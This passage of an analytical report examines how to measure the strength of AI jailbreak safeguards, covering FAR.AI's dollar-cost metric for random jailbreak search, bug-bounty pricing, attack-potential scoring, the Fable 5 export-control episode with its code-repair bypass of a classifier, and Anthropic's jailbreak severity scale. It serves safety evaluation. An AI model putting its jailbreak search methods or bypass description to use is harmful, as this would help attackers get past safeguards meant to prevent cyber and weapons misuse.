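Someone hoping for provable guarantees could reply that cryptography was once just as informal. It became a science when researchers defined exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. They could then prove that breaking a given system would require solving a specific mathematical problem, which let reviewers concentrate on a few such problems. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on these foundations, expects AI to take this further. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes a chance to discover "fundamental limits on what is required to break cryptosystems". If AI can help prove such limits for ciphers, it might also help engineers design AI safeguards that come with proofs.

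This is a good argument for proving what engineers can define exactly. A developer might prove that its software never sends an answer to a user before the classifier has approved it, which would rule out unprotected answers during a classifier outage. But a system can still fail outside the part the proof covers. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. In each case the fault was in what the designers had built on top of a mathematical assumption, not in the assumption itself.

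A proof about jailbreaks would be harder to produce, because it would need an exact definition of a harmful answer. So far, testers have only approximate definitions, such as the checklists FAR.AI's judge used. Without an exact definition, a developer could prove that every answer passes through the classifier, but not that the classifier labels it correctly.

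## Cost to attack an AI safeguard

A tester can estimate what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak by trying many candidates and seeing how many work. Testers use this method because nobody can count the steps needed to find a jailbreak, which is how cryptographers calculate the cost of an attack. FAR.AI estimated attackers' spending this way for the AI Security Leaderboard it published in July 2026, and Timm and colleagues call the result the dollar metric.

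### Pricing a search

The metric describes an attacker who goes through a pool of candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Candidates that survive this screen get a full test of 103 requests, which includes the first eight. The attacker stops at the first candidate that succeeds on about three quarters of them. The expected cost is the product of four numbers:

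cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

An attempt is one request with one candidate. Its price is the average amount the model's developer charges for processing the request and the answer.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how many candidates survive the screen. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and survivors get another 95. If s is the average chance of surviving, then:

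attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number of candidates expected to pass both the screen and the full test. Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing the full test from its measured success rate on requests, after an adjustment that lowers rates below about 77% and raises those above it. The adjustment treats a rate of 50% or less as zero and a rate of 90% as 100%.

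Redundancy corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. FAR.AI assembled its candidates from 67 building blocks. To measure how much two jailbreaks overlap, it divides the number of blocks they share by the number of different blocks in the two together, ignoring any block that every candidate contains. If each jailbreak has three blocks and they share two, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. For k equally reliable jailbreaks, the correction simplifies to:

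redundancy = 1 + (k − 1) × average overlap

Two jailbreaks that overlap by 50% therefore have a redundancy of 1.5, and jailbreaks that don't overlap have a redundancy of 1. The inputs in the following example are invented.

| Quantity | Invented input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Attempts per candidate | 10% of candidates survive the screen | 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 |
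| Candidates tried | 1,000 candidates, of which 20 should pass both stages | 1,000 / 20 = 50 |
| Redundancy | Those 20 overlap by about 2.6% on average | 1.5 |
| Expected cost | | $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $131 |

An attacker who skipped the screen and sent all 103 requests with every candidate would pay about $773, nearly six times as much. For the models that FAR.AI broke, skipping the screen raised the estimated cost by a factor of 5 to 11.

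Because the metric is in dollars, if a developer doubled its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would double without any change to the safeguards. Testers should therefore also publish the number of attempts, about 1,300 in this example.

The correction for redundancy is harder to justify. The attacker in the metric draws candidates at random from FAR.AI's pool, so only the number of working candidates affects how soon the attacker finds one. Suppose all 1,000 candidates worked and overlapped by 10% on average. The attacker would succeed with the first one, yet the redundancy would be about 101, and the metric would count the cost of 101 candidates. The correction therefore makes the weakest models look more expensive to break than they are. Timm and colleagues argue that ten distinct jailbreaks leave a model more exposed than ten variants of one idea. That makes sense for an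 attacker whose own tools might lack the idea, and for a developer who could stop all ten variants with one repair, but not for an attacker who draws at random from the pool.

### What FAR.AI found

The counts below include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of the first jailbreak in a domain |
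|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 in four domains, more than $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 in four domains, more than $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 in every domain |

When FAR.AI announced that attack costs varied more than a hundredfold, it was comparing Grok's $58 with the lower bound for the two models it couldn't break.

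FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing its spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks that random search found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues use the dollar metric to estimate the cost of finding the first one.

The two measures can rank domains in opposite orders. Of the four domains where Grok's safeguards were broken, cyber had the lowest average cost per jailbreak ($24) but the highest cost for the first jailbreak ($206). The correction for redundancy may explain much of this, since it adds the most where many working jailbreaks share the same parts.

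In FAR.AI's technical report, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology, and their average development cost of $58 includes jailbreaks that were universal in only one domain. The report therefore doesn't support the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which presents $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

Of the random candidates, 6.3% were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of those chosen by an experienced red-teamer. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. At these rates, someone with the red-teamer's judgement would need one or two candidates to break Grok, while a random search would need about 16. The two methods agreed closely on which combinations of model and domain were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models that broke. Random search can therefore find weak safeguards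 without an expert, although it understates how weak they are.

An attacker can also choose which model to attack. Someone who wants help with chemical weapons and would be satisfied with Grok's answers faces an estimated cost of $102, however strong Claude's safeguards are. This is one reason to judge a safeguard partly by uplift.

### Price bands and a minimum standard

Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if the first jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. FAR.AI broke the safeguards for eight combinations of model and domain. Seven of these were weak, and Gemini's cyber safeguard was moderate at $581. The safeguards FAR.AI did not break counted as strong, including those for biology in both Grok and Gemini.

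These labels don't correspond to what different attackers can afford. Many individuals could afford a $5,000 search, and it would be a trivial expense for the well-funded programme in the second row of Anthropic's table. The labels also depend on the attacker's method. If the attacker skips the screen, all four of Grok's broken domains change from weak to moderate, and Gemini's cyber safeguards are labelled strong, with a cost of $6,200.

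FAR.AI also published a test that doesn't use a price, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against combinations of the 67 building blocks. No known or easily discovered combination should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet this standard.

One advantage of the Minimal Standard over Anthropic's sentence is that an outsider can use it to show that a developer has fallen short. Its bar comes from defences that other developers already use, so a company that fails could have done better with known methods. A pass shows much less, because FAR.AI tested only 1,500 of more than 100 million possible combinations. FAR.AI warns that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security. The bar would also be low if the whole industry were careless.

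FAR.AI's July results predate the newest models, and recent tests of those models use other units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 and 71 attempts on average, respectively. That would produce only one break, which may not be a reusable jailbreak, and the tracker's percentages don't include the price of an attempt. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals under common adversarial techniques with four public evaluations. This index also measures behaviour rather than cost.

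### What "more than $14,200" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If 0.3% of possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working ones about 5% of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% work, so a random search would have to try at least 334 combinations on average to find one that does. Timm and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost $14,200.

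The conclusion that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much applies only to the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates worked, 63% of attackers would find one that worked for less than the average cost. One in ten would succeed within 35 candidates, at a cost of about $1,500.

The $14,200 figure is also doubtful, because Timm and colleagues give it both for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who sends all 103 requests for every candidate. By their formula, the two amounts can't be equal. When almost no candidates pass the screen, the attacker who screens sends about eight requests per candidate, so the search should cost about a thirteenth as much. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the one who does is about $1,100, which is only in the moderate band. If it is right for the attacker who screens, the other bound should be about $183,000.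 The same $14,200 also appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The jailbreak counts are therefore better evidence than the dollar bound for the claim that Fable 5 and Sol resist these attacks more strongly.

The bound also covers only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the model's replies. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, yet experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost less than half of $14,200. The institute's testers often broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours too, though they had inside information. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.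 Here’s How to Fix It*, which a member of the leaderboard team co-wrote, also cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

For the models that FAR.AI broke, the prices may understate what a newcomer would pay, because the metric assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. These include the building blocks, software to combine them, the test requests and an automated judge. If building similar tools took 80 hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $8,000, compared with $131 for the search in the earlier example. But the attacker would pay for them only once and could use them on every model. Timm and colleagues accept that, for an attacker without the tools, their figures indicate relative difficulty, not an absolute price. Their formula also leaves out the cost of replacing accounts that the developer bans.

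Automated adaptive search is reducing the expert labour that an attack needs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that a red-teaming model that OpenAI trained succeeded more often than human red-teamers.

### Letting the market set the price

A tester can avoid modelling the attacker's costs by offering money for jailbreaks and seeing who accepts. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed this approach for ordinary software. It defined a system's "cost to break" as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". This is the cost for whoever can do it most cheaply, by any method, whereas FAR.AI's metric estimates the average cost for one kind of attacker.

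Buying a working attack gives an upper bound on the cost to break. If a company pays $20,000 for one, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break was at most $20,000. To get a lower bound, the company offers $20,000 for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. At that point, Schechter argues, nobody believes they can find another for less than $20,000.

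A company that sets a fixed reward too high will overpay for many easy finds. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose the most efficient tester could find a vulnerability for $8,000 and the second most efficient for $15,000. The first would like to wait for a larger reward, but risks losing it to the second once the offer passes $15,000. The company should therefore receive a report when the reward is between the two amounts, which gives it a rough estimate of the cost of the cheapest attack.

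Schechter also pointed out that a company could buy attacks on a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. If the upper bound on the cost to break that product is below the lower bound for the company's own product, the company's product is harder to break. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase and keep the method secret. The comparison would hold only until the competitor repaired the flaw.

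The main advantage of using the price for AI safeguards is that it would include everything FAR.AI leaves out, such as labour, tools and adaptive methods. The upper bound requires few assumptions because someone has sold a jailbreak. The lower bound is much weaker because it assumes that everyone who could find a jailbreak knows about the offer, can take part and would rather report the jailbreak than use it. Someone who can sell it for more elsewhere also has no financial reason to report it.

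### What AI bounties reveal

AI companies already offer such rewards, but the amounts are a poor measure of how strong their safeguards are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* for ChatGPT agent, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also had top prizes of $25,000. These systems are unlikely to have cost exactly the same amount to break, yet the companies offered the same round number for each.

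The number of questions that a single prompt had to get answered also changed, from ten for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to five for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A larger reward can attract more skilled people, but it raises the lower bound on the cost of an attack only if they try and fail.

OpenAI's earlier prizes also went only to the first person or team to succeed, whereas Schechter's lower bound requires payment for every new vulnerability. Suppose ten equally skilled people compete for one $25,000 prize and expect somebody to win it. Each has a one in ten chance, so entering is worth $2,500 on average. Someone who expects to spend $5,000 on the search has no financial reason to enter. If nobody enters, the company can't conclude that a jailbreak would cost $25,000 to find.

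Restrictions on entry and scope weaken the evidence further. OpenAI selected the participants in its GPT-5.5 bounty, and its newer programme is private. There are good reasons to vet people who will try to extract dangerous biological information, but the person who could find a jailbreak most cheaply may not apply or may fail the vetting. The GPT-5.5 bounty also covered the model only in the Codex desktop application, and a jailbreak may be easier to find in another product that uses the same model.

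Participants must also consider whether the company will accept their jailbreak. Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim to have broken Fable 5, though no bounty was at issue. According to the journalist Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that some of the hacker's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Even if Anthropic was right, someone considering weeks of work has to allow for the chance of a similar rejection. A precise definition of success and an independent judge both reduce this risk.

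A developer could learn more by raising the reward on a published schedule, paying for every distinct jailbreak, and reporting how many people took part. It should also publish the date and amount of each payment. If the last payment was $30,000 and nobody claimed a $60,000 reward over several months, outsiders would at least have a range to compare with FAR.AI's estimates. That range would apply only to the people who could enter and the version they attacked.

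Neither approach accounts for the savings from sharing a jailbreak. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break could protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, unless the thief could spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, examined thieves who use one vulnerability against many organisations with the same system. The cost of a jailbreak can also be spread. If 1,000 people shared one that cost $14,200 to find, the cost would be $14.20 each. People who want to cause mass harm may not care about profit, so comparing the cost with the money they could make would not show whether it deters them.

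Some attackers don't have to pay to find a jailbreak because they already have one that works. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks the security company 0DIN already knew worked against Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN runs a feed of known jailbreaks, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers, and it counted all working jailbreaks, not just universal ones. Still, anyone who already had those 11 could get past Fable 5's safeguards on some requests for little more than the price of the requests.

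## Scoring one attack on several factors

Measuring an attack only in hours and dollars omits some of what it requires, such as inside information about the target. Laboratories that certify security products therefore score each attack on several factors and add up the points. Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was.

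### Points under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Laboratories follow a manual, ISO/IEC 18045, which contains a table for calculating "attack potential", the effort and resources an attack requires. The points below come from the 2017 edition. The last two columns apply them to a jailbreak like those the UK AI Security Institute found within hours in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards.

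| Factor | Points in the manual | The jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months | Several hours | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical | Details that OpenAI shared with the testers | 3 |
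| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | Less than a day, with a few accounts | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The lowest-scoring attack decides the product's rating. If that attack scores below 10, the product gets no rating. A score of 10 to 13 means the product resists attackers with "basic" attack potential. The next levels are "enhanced-basic" (14 to 19), "moderate" (20 to 24) and "high" (25 or more). This jailbreak would therefore limit GPT-5.6 to "basic" even if every other attack on it took months.

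GPT-5.6 could easily lose that rating too. The manual gives points for the knowledge an attack needs, and the institute's testers may have had more knowledge than this one required. If an outsider could find the same jailbreak without details from OpenAI, the total would drop to 7.

The time scale is too coarse for the breaches measured so far. The institute's times for its two unnamed systems, ten minutes and seven hours, both score zero. The window of opportunity is more useful, because a developer gets credit for catching attackers. Under the manual, access is difficult if the attack needs at least a month of access or at least 100 samples of the product. If an account counts as a sample, bans that made the attacker use up 100 accounts would raise the total from 10 to 19, which is "enhanced-basic". That may be too generous, since a new account costs much less than a new firewall.

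Adding points also fixes the relative weights of the factors. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds six points, the same as needing three months instead of one. For jailbreaks, the right weight for expertise may well be lower, because AI models can now supply some of it.

Despite these problems, the table lets developers make claims that testers can refute. For example, a demonstrated attack worth 19 points would disprove a developer's claim that its safeguard resists attackers with moderate potential.

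### Finding an attack and repeating it

Laboratories that test smart cards, such as bank cards, use a variant of this table from a group of European certification bodies. It divides an attack into identification, which is finding the attack and demonstrating it for the first time, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another card with the instructions from the first phase. The evaluator scores each phase and adds the two scores. In the 2013 edition, work lasting between a week and a month scores three points in identification but six in exploitation, because a slow attack is much less useful to a criminal who has to repeat it on every card.

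Suppose one expert finds a jailbreak in five days with an ordinary computer, using only public information. Finding the jailbreak, called identification, scores 2 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. A novice can then copy it in minutes with a computer, which scores 2 for equipment and 0 for every other factor. The total is 10, which is below the 16 required for the lowest rating.

A second jailbreak takes experts in several fields more than a month to identify, and requires closely guarded information and custom-built equipment. Identification scores 5 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 23. If a novice can still copy the result in minutes, copying adds only two points, and the total of 25 is enough for a rating of "moderate". But once somebody posts the instructions, everyone else only has to do the two-point copying step.

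Adding the scores for the two phases makes more sense for smart cards than for jailbreaks, because repeating a smart card attack often takes hours of laboratory work on each card. For jailbreaks, a tester should use the same two phases but publish their scores separately.

### The Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object.

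On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A formal letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

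The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

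Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed that no other outside expert had seen it. According to her account in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

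Anthropic accepted that the Amazon technique was a bypass but considered it minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. Anthropic also gave the tasks to weaker models, and several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

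The government seems to have worried more about what the model could do than about what the researchers had obtained from it. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

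Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because testing on flaws that were already public or planted by researchers is unlikely to show whether Fable 5 could find flaws that other models miss. A tester could settle this by applying the technique to code with known flaws that the weaker models had missed. If Fable 5 found them, the government's concern would have been justified even though the report was unimpressive.

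People outside the company also criticized the order. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against it, and that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" were behind it. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

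Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). His statement does not measure how dangerous the jailbreak had been or how much safer the model had become.

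### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July, it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

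| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
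| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A high score therefore means a dangerous jailbreak, whereas under the Common Criteria it means an attack that is hard to carry out. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

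*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless, tutorial-style example of a common database attack is CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix it quickly, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with other jailbreaks. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks can still keep the level down by choosing a low figure for capability gain at the start, and a zero there ends the assessment.

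Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a score depends on the date. Log4Shell is a flaw in widely used logging software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the flaw let attackers run their own programs on a huge number of servers. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it. The rule against lowering a score applies only within a single assessment, so a new assessment can come out lower as other tools improve.

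Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would also be CJS-0, even though the technique took little skill. Anthropic designed the scale just after a dispute in which it mainly argued that weaker models could do the same, and that argument is decisive under the scale. This choice is still reasonable, because the broader requirement in Anthropic's policy also concerns how much more likely people become to cause catastrophic harm. But the choice gives outsiders a reason to ask for an independent assessor.

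A baseline of existing tools creates another problem when several models are equally capable. Suppose two companies release similar models and one published technique jailbreaks both. Each company could report a capability gain of zero because attackers could get the same help from the other's jailbroken model. Assessors can prevent this by setting the baseline at a date before either jailbreak appeared and leaving out any tool whose dangerous abilities depend on the same technique.

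### What CVSS has taught the software industry

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the four axes as a solid foundation but warns that years of using CVSS have exposed several weaknesses in such scores.

One weakness of adding points across factors is that it treats ranked categories as numbers without evidence that the steps between them are of comparable size. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute raised this objection to CVSS in 2018. CVSS uses a more complicated formula, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a sum.

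Adding the scores can be justified if every point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that gives experts major help with one kind of attack might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 6. A public jailbreak that gives novices a little help might score 1, 1, 3 and 4 on the same axes, a total of 9. If each point triples the expected harm, the public jailbreak is 27 times as dangerous as the secret one. But if each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten and every other point only doubles it, the secret jailbreak is about 16 times as dangerous as the public one, even though its total is still lower.

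The 2023 version of CVSS avoids some of this by starting from experts' direct comparisons of groups of vulnerabilities. Designers of a jailbreak scale could similarly ask experts to rank a few dozen realistic jailbreaks by how worrying they are, then adjust the points until the scale reproduces that ranking.

Ease of weaponization and discoverability may also overlap. Anthropic says that an assessor should score ease assuming the attacker already knows the technique, but elsewhere says the score covers the skill needed for "reproducing or finding" it. An assessor who follows the second description would count the difficulty of finding a jailbreak twice. The smart-card table avoids this because evaluators score identification and exploitation in separate columns.

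Another criticism of CVSS is that it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A different system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based priorities require. None of the four CJS axes records whether attackers are using a jailbreak, yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Assessors could raise the level in such a case, but reporting known use separately would be clearer. A record of which jailbreaks criminals had used would also let researchers check whether the high-scoring ones did more harm.

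Resilient Cyber also objects that the same jailbreak matters much more in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This objection is strong when an outsider hijacks a company's AI agent, but weaker for the misuse Anthropic's policy addresses, because there the attacker is the user and chooses where to use the jailbreak.

The newsletter's other concern is that companies are drafting the scale used to assess their own models. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, control it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of an OWASP project that is developing a rival scoring system, but the AI companies still have a real conflict of interest.

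### Competing scales

That OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, was at version 0.8 at the time of the Fable 5 episode. It covers many problems besides jailbreaks, such as tampering with training data. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, from 0 to 10, that combines the range of models and vendors a jailbreak affects, the range of subjects it covers and the danger of the answers.

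A jailbreak that works on every company's models earns more points on 0DIN's scale, but it might earn fewer on Anthropic's CJS scale if the assessor treats the other models as tools that attackers already have. 0DIN's scale is useful for finding out how much of the industry has to make repairs, and Anthropic's for judging how much a particular model has added to the danger.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. An industry body's proposal has a better chance of wide adoption than one company's draft, but the companies it applies to would still control the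 scale.

### One jailbreak and the whole safeguard

A severity score describes one jailbreak and can help a developer decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic's commitment is about the strength of the safeguards as a whole, which depends on how hard it is to find any jailbreak that is serious enough. The two can differ widely, because safeguards that are strong overall can still have a weak spot. By Anthropic's account, testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 were "extraordinarily strong", even though a failure of the old ones had led the department to act. The testers and the department could both be right.

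Developers also can't measure a safeguard's strength by counting jailbreaks or averaging their severity scores. Suppose testers spend 50 hours on one safeguard and find 30 jailbreaks, all CJS-1. On another, they find nothing for 500 hours and then find a single CJS-4. The first safeguard has more jailbreaks, but the second has a much higher average severity. Reporting a few trivial jailbreaks as well would lower the second average without making the safeguard any stronger. Neither the count nor the average accounts for how long the testers searched.

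A severity scale is more useful for defining what counts as a breach. A tester could choose a level, such as CJS-3, and measure the time and cost of finding the first jailbreak at that level or above. The tester would have to leave discoverability out of the score, because it rises when someone publishes a jailbreak and partly measures the same difficulty as time to breach. The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks, so testers of chemical and biological safeguards would need a version with different examples and more weight on breadth.

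## Detection and repair time

The harm a jailbreak does depends on its severity and on how long it stays usable. "Sustainably" therefore refers partly to the exposure window, the time from a jailbreak's first use until a repair takes effect. Developers have published some figures on how fast they can build a repair, but much less on how long a jailbreak works before they notice it.

### Protection, detection and reaction

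A safe only has to hold until the guards arrive. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied the same reasoning to computer networks. In a later account, Schwartau gives the condition for a secure system as:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the barrier holds. D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react and stop it. If the barrier gives no protection, P is zero and the intruder is free to act for D + R, which Schwartau calls the exposure. Suppose a jewellery shop has a window that breaks at the first blow. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds.

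Schwartau recommended assuming that P, the time a computer network's defences would last, is zero, because nobody could measure it. Detection and reaction can be timed, and speeding them up lets a defender rely less on protection, as Schwartau argued in Times Higher Education.

A published jailbreak puts an AI developer in the jeweller's position, since anyone can copy it in minutes. But the jewels are gone in two minutes, whereas Anthropic expects an amateur weapon-builder to need weeks or months of guidance. If H is how long the attacker needs the model's help after getting past the safeguard, the condition becomes:

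H > D + R

If an attacker needs six weeks of help and the developer can repair a jailbreak ten days after detecting it, the developer has 32 days to detect it. A safeguard that experts can break within hours might therefore still be adequate.

For hacking, H may be much shorter. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, but an AI agent could get through those in an afternoon, long before a ten-day repair is finished. Attackers also keep the answers they already have, so three separate two-week windows could give them as much help as one six-week window.

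The inequality also needs to hold for individual jailbreaks, not just on average. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of P, D and R in a public database of security breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days, but about 72% of victims noticed sooner than that, and the longest delay was six years. Only four incidents had exact figures for both discovery time and extraction time, and in all four the intruders had extracted the data before the victim noticed. Because delays vary this much, a developer should publish the share of windows that last longer than H, not only the average.

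### Six steps from first use to retest

A developer can record a time for each step of the exposure window, but part of each step may stay hidden.

| Step | What the developer can log | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First use | The earliest stored conversation in which the jailbreak worked | Earlier uses in conversations that nobody kept or searched |
| Detection | When a monitor raised an alert or someone sent a report | How long the finder kept the jailbreak private |
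| Confirmation | When staff reproduced the jailbreak and rated its severity | Time lost on genuine reports that staff rejected |
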